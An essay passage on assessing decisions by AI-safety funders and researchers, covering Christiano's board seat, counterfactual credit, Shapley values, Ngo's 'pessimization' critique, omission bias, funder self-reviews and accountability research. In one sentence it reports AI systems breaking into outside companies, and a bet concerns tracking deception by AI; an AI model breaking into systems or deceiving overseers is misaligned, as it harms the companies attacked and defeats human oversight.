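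For Christiano's appointment, these questions would be fair to ask in September 2027, when his one-year estimate runs out:

1. **What did he ask for before accepting?** If he secured promises of staff, information and freedom to speak, and OpenAI broke them, he chose reasonably and was let down. If he never asked, he was careless even if things go well.
2. **Does the committee have full-time staff of its own?** As of September 2026 there was no public sign of any.
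3. **Has OpenAI explained when and why the committee intervened?** The number of delays isn't enough, because a year without any could mean that the models were safe or that the committee was passive.
4. **Do outside evaluators confirm that they have the access OpenAI promised?** On 12 September Altman committed to giving them ongoing access like an employee's. METR could say whether it has this.
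5. **Has the committee said whether it examined the October dismissals?** It could give a conclusion without revealing personal details. OpenAI could also publish its rules for working with outside safety groups.
6. **Has Christiano said whether the committee gets the information and cooperation it needs?** He can answer this yes or no without disclosing anything confidential.

Good answers to the middle four questions wouldn't all be to Christiano's credit. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face incident, and federal regulators have demanded documents about OpenAI's safety incidents, so the company might improve under that pressure alone. One would want records or testimony showing what he pushed for before giving him much of the credit.

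A resignation shouldn't automatically count against the choice either. If he left and explained which request OpenAI had refused, the public would learn something it could hardly have learned without someone on the board. If he left without explanation, Ngo's objection would look much stronger.

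## Unknown alternatives and the division of credit and blame

If Christiano had turned down his seat on OpenAI's board, the company would have had to appoint someone else, and nobody will ever know who. Every decision in this history has a similar unknown alternative. People accused of causing harm can nearly always answer that it would have happened anyway, and critics can't check.

That answer is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have supplied the same money or work. The claim is sometimes true, but it is easy to abuse because the person making it chooses which alternative to imagine. For example, a researcher who joins an AI laboratory and is blamed for speeding up AI can imagine that a more reckless person would have taken the job. When claiming credit for making AI safer, the same researcher can imagine that the job would have gone unfilled.

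People can also help create the alternative they later point to. In his original email to Musk about founding OpenAI, Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. OpenAI then became the rival that Anthropic has to keep up with. Ngo points out in *What just happened?* that Amodei, before he left OpenAI, did a lot to make it such a strong rival.

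### Offers, discoveries and documents

The best evidence that a funder was replaceable would be a firm offer from another funder, made before the first one committed. A later offer is less useful because the first funder's approval may have prompted it. Moskovitz thinks the OpenAI grant mostly displaced other money, and Tallinn thinks venture capitalists would have backed Anthropic anyway. Both views are informed guesses by the funders themselves.

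For research, the nearest equivalent is a parallel discovery. If two groups find the same thing independently within a month, neither made much difference by finding it. But a discovery can stay obscure for a long time. According to Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, it took a few years for chain-of-thought prompting to become known beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on language models. Laboratories then started training models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. Someone else did find the technique, but not immediately. Conjecture is arguing against speeding up AI, and "a few years" is vague, but even the gap of over a year that Ngo reports is long in this field.

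To show what would have happened anyway, parallel work also has to be independent. DeepMind built its own large language model, Gopher, but by Ngo's account it made a serious push only after Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2, and although he couldn't say so explicitly, he could tell his new colleagues to hurry. He had also worked on RLHF at both laboratories, so neither Gopher nor DeepMind's RLHF work clearly shows what DeepMind would have done without OpenAI.

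Documents and testimony can establish who did what, which people often get wrong in hindsight. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby wrote that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano had set off the AI race. He was referring to GPT-2, and Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported scaling it up. Ngo made a similar mistake. He wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, then withdrew the claim after readers pointed to evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

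### Effects that add up to zero or 300%

Credit is hard to divide even when everyone knows what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a new laboratory needs $10 million to open, and two funders each give it the full amount. Each funder's counterfactual effect is zero, because the laboratory would still have opened with the other's money, but it would not have opened if both had refused.

Suppose three funders each give a third of the money, and the laboratory can't open with less. Each can truthfully say that the laboratory wouldn't have opened without them, but if each claims credit for the whole effect, the claims add up to 300%.

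The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to make the shares add up to 100%. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time. Each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds, and their Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival:

share of *i* = average of [*v*(earlier arrivals and *i*) − *v*(earlier arrivals)],

where *v* is what a group could achieve by itself. When either of two funders is enough, the first to arrive opens the laboratory. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a half. When all three are needed, the laboratory opens only when the last one arrives. Each comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third.

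| | Counterfactual effect of each funder | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two funders, either enough | 0% | 0% | 1/2 |
| Three funders, all needed | 100% | 300% | 1/3 |

These shares depend on who is counted as a contributor. If a third rich donor would also have paid for the first laboratory, and we count that donor, the other two donors' shares fall to a third each, and the third donor gets a third of the credit without having spent anything. The method also needs a value for every group that might have formed. Ten contributors can form 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 groups, and we have observed what happened with only one of them.

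Shapley values also don't depend on what anyone knew. A donor whom the founders deceived gets the same share as one who knew their plans, so the shares can't be used directly to assign blame. They can also mislead a funder deciding what to do next. If someone else has already paid the full $10 million, a second $10 million achieves nothing, even though the formula would give the second funder half the credit.

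But they do capture something that counterfactual effects miss. Ngo argues that when two groups both try to do something bad, and either would have succeeded alone, both are responsible. It would be strange to say that nobody was responsible for the harm.

### Ngo's case against the alignment community

In mid-2026, Ngo published the first two posts of a planned five-part retrospective on the past decade of AI alignment. He says the community planned to advance alignment ahead of capabilities but mostly pushed the world in the opposite direction, while some of its members gained a lot of power. People working in the name of alignment helped scale up language models at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and then added RLHF.

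He calls this "pessimization", a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He attributes it partly to what he calls jumping down the slippery slope, in which someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it hardly matters, and ends up as one of the main forces behind it. His examples include Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, which looked like a small share of the laboratory's money but wasn't.

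ChatGPT is his most important example. He expects that its developers told themselves someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. But the likeliest people to do so were alignment researchers at the other two laboratories, who were reasoning in the same way. Suppose the staff of each laboratory think that each of the other two has a 70% chance of going ahead. If the others decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

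1 − 0.3² = 91%,

so refusing seems almost pointless. But if the same argument sways all three, they will probably all go ahead or all refuse, and the 91% is badly wrong. This is why Ngo wants people to choose as if they were also choosing for others who think like them.

Ngo also criticises arguments about "overhangs", which are stocks of unused potential, such as computing power that a new method could suddenly exploit. Some researchers argued that using up an overhang early would make later progress slower and safer. Ngo objects that people defended speeding up whatever they happened to work on, and assumed that something else would limit progress later. By the time they had found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, hardly anything was left to limit it. He also says the argument has become impossible to refute, because its defenders can always imagine a worse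 alternative to what happened.

One reader replied that Ngo had the argument wrong. The reader said everyone agreed that work done now would bring advanced AI sooner. The argument was that progress would be slower *once AI became dangerous*, because fewer chips would exist by then, and that time at that stage is especially valuable for research and politics. This defence is coherent, but nobody can test it yet, which is part of Ngo's complaint.

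Ngo says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he can't reliably reason about consequences on that scale. But he is confident that people who keep producing the opposite of what they intend shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that doesn't hold them to account. He concludes that the alignment community can no longer justify seeking power by pointing to its good intentions. Accountability, to him, means honest public discussion of what went wrong, which should then affect whom people work for and fund.

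### Replies

The simplest reply came from a reader who argued that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI was weak, and that telling people AI would be hugely important was bound to tempt some of them to build it. The reader doubted that a much better ratio of alignment to capabilities was feasible. If it wasn't, it isn't clear that anyone made a mistake.

This is a good explanation of why alignment progressed slowly, but it doesn't explain why people worried about AI had to build it themselves. They could have refused, as MIRI and a few others did with some of their ideas. The effect of refusing would again depend on replaceability. Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on. One commenter estimated that the community accelerated AI by two to four years at most, and did not think abstaining would have mattered much, though others would consider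 two extra years a great deal.

Another objection uses Ngo's own rule about choosing for others. If everyone who worries about AI refused to build it, only people who don't worry would be left to do so.

Ngo seems to prefer an alternative in which Open Philanthropy gave MIRI far more money. Its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000, about a tenth of what it gave Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley around the same time. Wei Dai replied that a bigger grant would have paid for MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, which he considers just as bad a strategic error.

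When Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016, Dai cited a version from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former MIRI researcher who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI. He added that by 2016 MIRI had moved at least partway towards a narrower plan for an AI that would perform one decisive task. His evidence is suggestive but incomplete. Ngo's defence was that MIRI's plan began with theory and so failed harmlessly. This is convincing about what happened with the money MIRI had, but nobody knows what MIRI would have done with ten times as much.

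Other readers thought Ngo was wrong about Anthropic. One accepted that it had sped up AI but argued that it had also done more good alignment work than whichever company would have taken its place, and would probably support a pause. Ngo answered that this reasoning can become circular: altruistic people should have power, so whatever gives them power is good, so they shouldn't give any up. He said he would feel significantly better about Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment. Ngo is right about the danger, but the reader's argument isn't circular, because it includes a prediction about Anthropic that can be tested if governments propose a serious pause.

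### Whether the argument depends on the outcome

Ngo says his case is about conduct, which should protect it from outcome bias, and part of it is protected. OpenAI's safety researchers avoided criticising their employer in public. Ngo now admits with horror that he voted down a forum post about the community's silence on AI companies because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. Both would still have happened if scaling had stopped working in 2020 and GPT-3 had remained a curiosity. Altman also argued that faster progress would help to use up spare computing power, then planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, a contradiction that would count against him whatever became of AI.

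The charge of pessimization is different because it is about a result, producing the opposite of what one intended. It also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Ngo's readers disagreed about which alternative to use. Alignment would probably be further ahead today if everyone in the community had worked only on it. But one reader thought it would be further behind if the community had never existed, and by that standard the plan worked.

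The pattern is also less extensive than it looks. Language models took off at three laboratories largely for the same reason, that scaling worked, so these are closer to one backfire than three. Ngo also treats good and bad results differently. He told Sam Marks that most of what had gone better than expected was luck, but he treats the acceleration as evidence of bad judgment. He may be right about both, but he would need to show it case by case. He partly backed down in one case, accepting that some of the RLHF work may have been a reasonable bet.

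Marks told Ngo that for him the crucial question was whether this research had in fact made things worse. He recognised his own approach in Christiano's, and said he would give it up if it had done harm. Ngo replied that the answer depends on counterfactuals that nobody can reliably evaluate. That is a fair reason to look at conduct instead, but evidence of skewed reasoning only justifies trusting people less, and doesn't show that their work did more harm than good.

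Ngo has suggested that the community should treat appeals to such counterfactuals as rationalisation by default, unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity, for example by criticising their own employer. One reader objected that this would demand too much conformity and rule out good plans along with bad ones. A milder rule would be to ask people to write down, before they act, what they think will happen without them. This wouldn't show what would actually have happened, but it would stop them from choosing a convenient counterfactual later.

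### The grading date

These verdicts are also provisional, because the biggest effects of advanced AI haven't happened yet. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. If hurrying AI increases that risk by a tenth of its value, it adds 4 to 5 percentage points on his old estimate and less than 1 on his new one. The same acceleration would look far less harmful after January, though nobody had learned anything new about the people responsible.

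Opinion can also move the other way. After AI systems broke into outside companies that summer, Ngo found it bizarre that a reader could still say technical AI safety had become surprisingly good. Later events can also change how people judge restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back, which Ngo praises. One reader thinks that if Anthropic had released Claude before ChatGPT, it might now have the public influence that OpenAI has. If Anthropic would have used that influence better, holding Claude back was a serious mistake.

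Waiting longer won't remove the problem entirely. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to write a verdict, so the verdicts people do write will be too favourable on average. One commenter on Ngo's post allowed for this when proposing a bet that Ryan Greenblatt would settle in 30 years, if they were still alive. The commenter offered $90 against $10 that no present technique comes close to reliably tracking deception by AI.

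A simple example shows how a later event could reverse a verdict. Suppose that founding a safety-minded AI company in 2021 added one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up AI. Suppose also that the company will reduce the risk by three points if its support makes an international pause possible, and otherwise by nothing. An observer in 2026 who gives this a 20% chance would expect a benefit of

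0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points,

which is less than the harm, and would call the founding a mistake. If the pause happens in 2029, the founding looks good by two points. If government papers released in 2040 show that the pause would have happened without the company, it looks bad again by one point.

The quality of the decision stays the same throughout. With these numbers, founding the company was worthwhile if it had more than a one in three chance of making a pause possible, so the founders chose well only if they had good reason in 2021 to believe the chance was that high.

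## Which decisions get reviewed, and how organisations describe their mistakes

Critics tend to review decisions that were large, well documented, tied to a named person or organisation, and dramatic in how they ended. They seldom review refusals, delays or quiet successes. For example, people argue about whether Anthropic should have been founded, but if another group of researchers worried about AI risk considered starting a company in 2021 and decided against it, hardly anyone knows, and nobody writes about whether they were right.

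Even if every published verdict were fair and free of outcome bias, the verdicts would still cover an unrepresentative sample of decisions. A reader could conclude that the AI safety community's worst errors were rash actions only because rash actions are easier to find.

### Omission bias

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful action more severely than an equally harmful failure to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, asked students about a tennis player who hopes his opponent will fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it first and the player says nothing. His intention is the same in both, but students often judged him more harshly when he recommended the dressing.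 These students tended to think that his silence hadn't caused the illness.

This makes some sense in ordinary life, because we usually learn more about what a person wanted from how they act. The students already knew what the tennis player wanted, so that excuse doesn't apply to them.

Omissions are also harder to find, since they often can't be traced to a particular date. Berger (2024), who runs Open Philanthropy, gives an example from global health in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. The funder had thought of lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund since 2019, and in 2021 received a report it had commissioned, but took another two and a half years to begin serious work. In between, it made three grants on the problem. Staff postponed the work at different points because another funder was already active, because they wanted more research, and because they were waiting for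 a budget decision. Berger thought each choice seemed reasonable in isolation, but that together they caused a "painfully long delay".

Success can also reduce scrutiny. In March 2022 an Open Philanthropy team that funded recruitment and training reported that it had become more confident in its past grants, because grantees seemed to be bringing in promising people at a good rate. It had therefore begun to spend less time evaluating opportunities. The number of promising recruits doesn't show whether their later work did any good, and reducing evaluation makes a team less likely to find out, though it may have been a sensible use of a small team's time.

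### Credit for ideas left unpublished

Restraint is the hardest kind of omission to credit. Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague kept quiet about its ideas for getting more out of language models, which included giving them space to work through a problem and building better software around them. In a comment on *What just happened?*, Kulveit complained that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". He thought that if the group had pursued these ideas, it might have grown and made its members richer and more famous.

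Kulveit added that even praise for integrity tends to go to people who first did something visible. His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI, left, and used the attention that former OpenAI researchers get to warn about AI. Someone with better foresight might never have joined, and then few people would have heard their warning. A reply, apparently from Ngo, named Ben Hoffman as a rough example of such a person. Hoffman objected to OpenAI in 2017, and the wider community took little notice.

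Kulveit's group didn't do as badly as his comment might suggest. Another reader found records of about $2 million in past funding. Kulveit replied that his complaint was mostly about 2023 to 2025, and that the group had been growing fairly fast since the start of 2026. The group survived holding back, but nobody can tell how much larger it would otherwise have become.

The same reader raised a more basic difficulty, that anyone can claim to have refrained from something. Someone else suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but if the author publishes the text years later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the author had written exactly those words by the time the hash was published. Another participant had considered this but decided against it, because showing that an idea was *good* would take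 a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Others pointed out that having an idea is a small part of making it work.

These objections limit what a hash can prove. It could still distinguish a group that withheld something specific from one that had nothing, but it couldn't show that the silence slowed anyone down. Laboratories have since trained models to reason step by step and built elaborate software around them. Kulveit's ideas were therefore real, but his group's silence didn't keep them from others for long.

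### Refused grants and political advocacy

Funders usually record much more about the projects they back than about those they turn down. According to Prieto, Open Philanthropy added staff predictions to its database only after approving the grant. Its study of 2,850 predictions therefore can't show whether its rejections were right.

This gap makes even an impressive record hard to interpret. Suppose a funder approves 50 of 200 proposals, and 25 of those turn out to be excellent. Whether the funder chose well depends on how many of the 200 could have been excellent, which the list of approved grants doesn't show. If only 40 could have been, the funder chose well, because picking 50 at random would have found about ten. If 100 could have been, picking at random would have done just as well, and the funder turned down 75 excellent projects.

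The argument over political advocacy is a real dispute of this kind. In 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group counted about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, and argued that funders already had plenty of policy ideas but too few people to get them through Congress. The group's head blamed this partly on grantmaking teams made up mostly of people with research backgrounds. Several of the main AI safety funders had refused to support the group, so its head had an obvious stake in the question.

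A ratio of three to one doesn't show that funders chose badly, because advocacy can backfire. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described a growing and well-organised lobby against AI safety regulation, and wondered whether avoidable oversteps by safety advocates had helped to provoke it. More advocates might have won better laws or provoked stronger opposition. To judge the funders' choice, we would need to know what they expected from the advocacy groups they refused and from the research they funded instead. They haven't published such a comparison.

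Open Philanthropy gave the group some reasons, including doubts about its lobbying record, but no scores or benchmarks. Outsiders can read the refusal only because the group published it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, sent the group a standard rejection, although its managers score applications from −5 to +5. A fund that kept such scores could later check what became of the projects it had narrowly refused, at least those that found money elsewhere.

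### Published reasons attract criticism

Organisations that publish less about their decisions are harder to criticise. Open Philanthropy published the amount of its 2017 grant to OpenAI, its reasons, and the fact that its director lived with two of OpenAI's researchers. Critics then quoted all of this against it. When Anthropic announced its first funding round, its investors published neither their individual amounts nor their reasons, so critics in 2021 had much less information to use, but this doesn't show that the investors had thought more carefully.

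In a summary of one of its essays, Open Philanthropy says it no longer finds it "mysterious that transparency is so rare among major foundations". If an organisation hasn't published its reasons for a decision, a fair reviewer should treat them as missing information rather than as evidence of a clean record. The reviewer should also give some credit to organisations that supply evidence against themselves.

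### Four ways of keeping score

MIRI used to grade its public research each year on a scale where 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". The table combines the scores in MIRI's review of 2017 with its scores for 2018. Forecasts are in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 2 (3) |
| Embedded world-models | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 2 (2) | 1 (3) |
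| Robust delegation | 3 (3) | 4 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 (2) |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 (2) |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 (2) |

For three years, no area fell short of its forecast. In 2018 three of the five fell short, and MIRI then stopped registering forecasts. It stopped because of its privacy rule, though the timing looks suspicious. MIRI had kept more of its work private than it expected, so the public scores no longer measured its overall progress.

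Few organisations publish anything as easy to check as these numbers, but the numbers have weaknesses. Seven of the first nine forecasts were a 3, which is close to making no forecast. For 2018, the same researcher made and scored the predictions. The scale also measures progress within a line of research, not whether the research was worth doing, so MIRI could have scored 5 every year on theories that no AI developer would ever use. MIRI's admission in 2020 that its newer research had largely failed was more informative than any of the scores.

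Open Philanthropy's forecasts are more precise because each gives a probability and a deadline. Prieto found that events staff considered more than 90% likely happened only slightly more than half the time, though this is based on just eight predictions. The larger problem was that staff often couldn't tell which events would happen. Prieto says most forecasts took seconds or minutes to write, and doubts whether spending longer on them would be worthwhile. Staff had scored only 743 of the 1,345 predictions that were ready for scoring, and the unscored ones may differ from those.

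The funder's "notable lessons" page is less about mistakes than its title suggests. Most of its 28 entries explain how the funder chooses causes and makes grants. One describes three subjects on which Karnofsky changed his mind, including AI risk, but none is about a grant that failed. An early version from 2015, Good Ventures' *Notable Lessons from the Open Philanthropy Project*, was for "people who are new to following our work".

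80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism keep pages about their mistakes. 80,000 Hours says it let people associate it too closely with "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The Centre lists badly handled interviews for a fellowship it ran in 2016. A permanent page makes old errors harder to forget than an annual letter does, but the organisation still decides what to include.

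### What a funder admits

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) makes its real admissions of error in its chief executive's annual letters, the latest of which is the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The table sorts the main admissions by type.

| What Berger admits | Letter | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting the FTX Future Fund to grant tens of billions of dollars | 2024 | Wrong prediction |
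| Taking years to act on lead poisoning | 2024 | Bad process |
| Only doubling the staff for catastrophic risks while grants grew more than sevenfold | 2024 | Poor execution |
| Helping to buy Wytham Abbey, which fell below the funder's standard after FTX failed | 2024 | Bad luck, and "we would do it again" |
| Not objecting to the Abbey's likely effect on other groups' reputations | 2024 | Bad process |
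| Expanding technical AI safety funding too slowly | 2025 | Wrong prediction and poor execution |
| Expecting AI progress to slow down | 2026 | Wrong prediction |

Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford, appears twice because Berger considers the funding decision separately from the harm to other organisations' reputations, while critics often merge the two. When the funder agreed to the purchase, FTX seemed likely to provide a lot of money. Berger argues that if a funder's expected funding halves and none of its past grants look worse, it must have been too cautious before. But he thinks he should have foreseen that people would mock an "effective altruist castle" and that organisations with no part in the purchase would suffer for it. He was joint chief executive at the time and thought it wasn't his place to intervene.

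"We would do it again" is the easiest of these categories to abuse. Berger gives a reason that readers can assess, but the MIRI employee who called a failed research push "absolutely the right bet" gave donors much less basis for judging that claim.

Three of the seven admissions are about acting too slowly. Berger mostly regrets not doing more of what he still believes in, whereas outsiders mostly criticise a funder for what it did. His regrets may well be sincere, and they help to correct for omission bias. They are also fairly easy to admit, because saying "we should have expanded sooner" implies that the work was good. Admitting that the purchase of the Abbey was a mistake doesn't imply this, and the purchase had already attracted public ridicule.

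Regret about slowness can itself involve outcome bias. Berger says the funder held back on technical AI safety partly because its earlier grants had disappointed it and partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. Those were reasonable grounds for caution. He also faults the funder's reasoning, saying it was too slow to notice that better AI models were making the research more useful. The funder has since raised its spending in this area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. His criticism of its reasoning would hold even if the extra money achieves little.

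### The missing grant

The 2017 grant to OpenAI does not appear on the lessons page or in any of the three letters. An annual letter needn't revisit an old grant, but the 2026 letter covers a decade. In its section "Early bets compound", Berger celebrates the funder's early work on AI safety without mentioning the OpenAI grant, which in 2017 was the funder's largest in the field.

Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, quotes Berger as saying that the early AI bets "have aged really well". It is unclear whether he includes OpenAI, and he is judging the bets by what happened afterwards. In the same interview he also argues that a small chance of an enormous effect was worth attention when few others took it seriously. This is a better reason for the bets because it would have been just as true if AI progress had stalled.

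Berger's 2025 letter likewise calls Karnofsky's 2016 forecast "very prescient in hindsight". Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of at least 10% within 20 years. If it arrives in time, a forecast of exactly 10% would get a Brier score of

(1 − 0.1)² = 0.81,

far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. This is a harsh test, since Karnofsky said "at least" and many people at the time would have given a much lower number. But it shows that the forecast was valuable because 10% was enough to justify acting, not because it predicted rapid progress.

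The omission of OpenAI also falls short of the funder's standards. Good Ventures says it wants philanthropists to share their "results, and mistakes". Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We’re Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, said Open Philanthropy's mission included sharing its findings "so that anyone can build on our work". The OpenAI grant was made a year earlier, and nobody has published the promised review of it.

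Individuals have been no more open about their mistakes. In *What just happened?*, Ngo gives Christiano some credit for writing a retrospective on RLHF, though he finds it defensive, and says that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and most other influential figures haven't written one. He prefers personal accounts to group statements because no individual has to answer for a group statement. Berger's letters come closer to what Ngo wants than most, since he writes "I personally made a mistake" about the Abbey.

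### What a useful self-review contains

A self-review should begin with the exact wording of the original forecast. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that old long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to judge. A forecast that "the partnership will be valuable" has this problem, unlike one that gives "a 60% chance that OpenAI will adopt a policy we proposed by 2020". Open Philanthropy started recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, so it may have some for the OpenAI grant that it could still publish.

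Organisations benefit from agreeing in advance on what will follow from failure. Before the purchase of Wytham Abbey, Open Philanthropy, the funder, agreed with Effective Ventures that it would ask for a sale if the venue proved not to be cost-effective enough, and it later did so. The agreement gave Open Philanthropy a way to respond to a poor result, whether or not the purchase was a good decision.

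The review should also list the options the organisation rejected and the reasons it gave at the time. The simplest method for a funder would be to pick ten approved grants and ten rejected applications at random every year or two and find out what became of them. A random sample would include delays and dull successes that no critic would choose. It would miss projects that nobody proposed, so staff would have to add those from memory, which risks hindsight bias.

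GiveWell has come close to this kind of routine check. GiveWell (2024) gathered 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023 and examined the 198 whose results it knew. Before that, it had looked at such predictions only one at a time. In 2023, its staff also looked for flaws in their case for GiveWell's four top charities, without waiting for one of them to fail. *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025) lists the four mistakes they found and ten areas that needed more work. The staff estimated that fixing these could add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million. GiveWell later checked how much its grants had changed. AI safety funders would find this harder because they can't measure their results in lives saved, but they could search their reasoning for errors in the same way.

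However, GiveWell's staff were checking their own organisation's work. An outside reader would be more likely to question assumptions that insiders share. That reader should see the private records, choose some of the cases, and be free to publish a disagreement. Ideally, they would assess the original reasoning before learning the result, though this is impossible for a decision as famous as the OpenAI grant.

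Finally, a review should report failures alongside lucky successes. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a programme for training AI safety researchers, then a side project, whose first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts of about 100 fellows each year. Berger says that many of the most important grants didn't look important at first. If the funder expected little from MATS, its success is better evidence for making many small grants than for the funder's skill in picking this one. Readers could judge this better if the letter said what the funder predicted in 2019 and named some side projects from that period that failed.

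## How the expectation of blame affects decisions

People can decide differently when they know that others may review their decisions. A grantmaker who expects others to judge her by results has a reason to choose whatever is easiest to defend, avoid bets that could fail in public, and write less down.

Take a grant with a 10% chance of success, the kind that hits-based giving recommends. If a hit earns her credit C and a miss earns her blame B, making the grant helps her career only if

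0.1C > 0.9B,

so the credit has to be more than nine times the blame. Refusing costs her almost nothing, since hardly anyone reviews refusals.

Process accountability is supposed to remove this incentive. It holds people answerable for how they decided, while outcome accountability holds them answerable for the results. Under process accountability, a well-reasoned decision therefore gets the same credit whether it succeeds or fails. In the pure form that Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, evaluators give minimal weight to how good the results were.

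### Process and outcome accountability

Early experiments mostly favoured process accountability. People who had to answer for results tended to stick with losing investments, think in less complex ways and make worse decisions. But nearly all these experiments lasted only a single session, and the experimenters knew the right answers and how to reach them.

A much longer experiment had the opposite result. From August 2014 to June 2015, volunteers in a tournament for an American intelligence research agency forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. Researchers gave three groups the same training but scored one on accuracy, one on process, and one on both. Half of the process score was for habits that had predicted accuracy in earlier years, and half was for how useful other forecasters found the group's written reasoning. The table shows the accuracy of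 each group's averaged forecasts, using a version of the Brier score where 0 is perfect and always saying 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. It also shows how often people who read a group's reasoning then changed their own forecasts.

| Accountable for | Brier score | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

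The outcome group was the most accurate, and its lead over the process group grew during the season. For individual forecasters, the gap was small and depended on how the researchers measured accuracy. The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their minds improved by about the same amount whichever group had persuaded them.

These forecasters could answer up to 137 questions and got clear results every few weeks. Someone deciding whether to fund an AI laboratory may face that choice once, and people still dispute how the 2017 OpenAI grant turned out. With so little feedback, funders can learn much less from results and are more likely to learn the wrong lesson. The tournament is a good reason to score a funder's short-term forecasts for accuracy, but it gives little support for judging the funder's largest bets by how they turned out.

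Process accountability is also risky because it can lead people to stick too closely to the rules. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguished this error from straying too far from the rules. A grantmaker judged only on procedure can document every decision correctly and still fund a portfolio that achieves nothing.

The effect of expected blame also depends on whether critics want consistent things. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) described "accountability ping-pong", in which politicians blame intelligence agencies for missing threats and then for raising false alarms. It argued that this rewards symbolic reforms over real ones. Open Philanthropy has been in a similar position. One forum user observed that people had criticised it both for leaving grantees too quickly and for not leaving quickly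 enough. Both complaints could be right about different grants, but a funder that expects criticism either way has little reason to learn from it.

### Defensive managers and doctors

*C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) reports a survey of 950 managers in a large German public administration. It defines a decision as defensive if the manager thought one option was best for the organisation but chose another to protect themselves. On average, managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and four in five admitted to at least one.

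Much of this had little to do with blame for results. Of the examples the managers gave, 35% were about avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates and 19% were about giving in to superiors. One manager wanted to avoid a confrontation, so he kept a senior colleague he expected to do serious harm, and parts of the service then stalled for 16 months. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated failures as something to learn from, but the survey can't show which caused which.

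*Coping with uncertainty* (2025) provides some causal evidence from an experiment in which 315 managers responded to hypothetical scenarios. Managers made more defensive choices when admitting mistakes felt unsafe in the team and the leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader offset the effect of an unsafe team. If this holds outside hypothetical scenarios, a funder's staff might take reasonable risks even where admitting mistakes feels unsafe, as long as they trust their boss.

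Medicine has better data on what people do, as opposed to what they say. Defensive medicine means treating patients in ways that protect the doctor from lawsuits, such as ordering unnecessary scans. *C. Y. A.* cites a survey in which 93% of American doctors admitted to it. But *Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* reports estimates from various countries ranging from 6.7% to 99.8%, so the surveys almost certainly weren't all measuring the same thing.

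NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) summarises a study by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber that used a quirk of American military law. Active-duty patients can't sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Their families and retired personnel can sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber compared active-duty patients' care on and off base, and used the other patients to correct for general differences between the hospitals. They also looked at patients who gained the right to sue because their base hospital closed.

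Patients who couldn't sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with no evidence of worse health. Military doctors are more often salaried and their patients are healthier than average, so the figures may differ outside the military. In the published version, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Frakes and Gruber called the evidence "suggestive".

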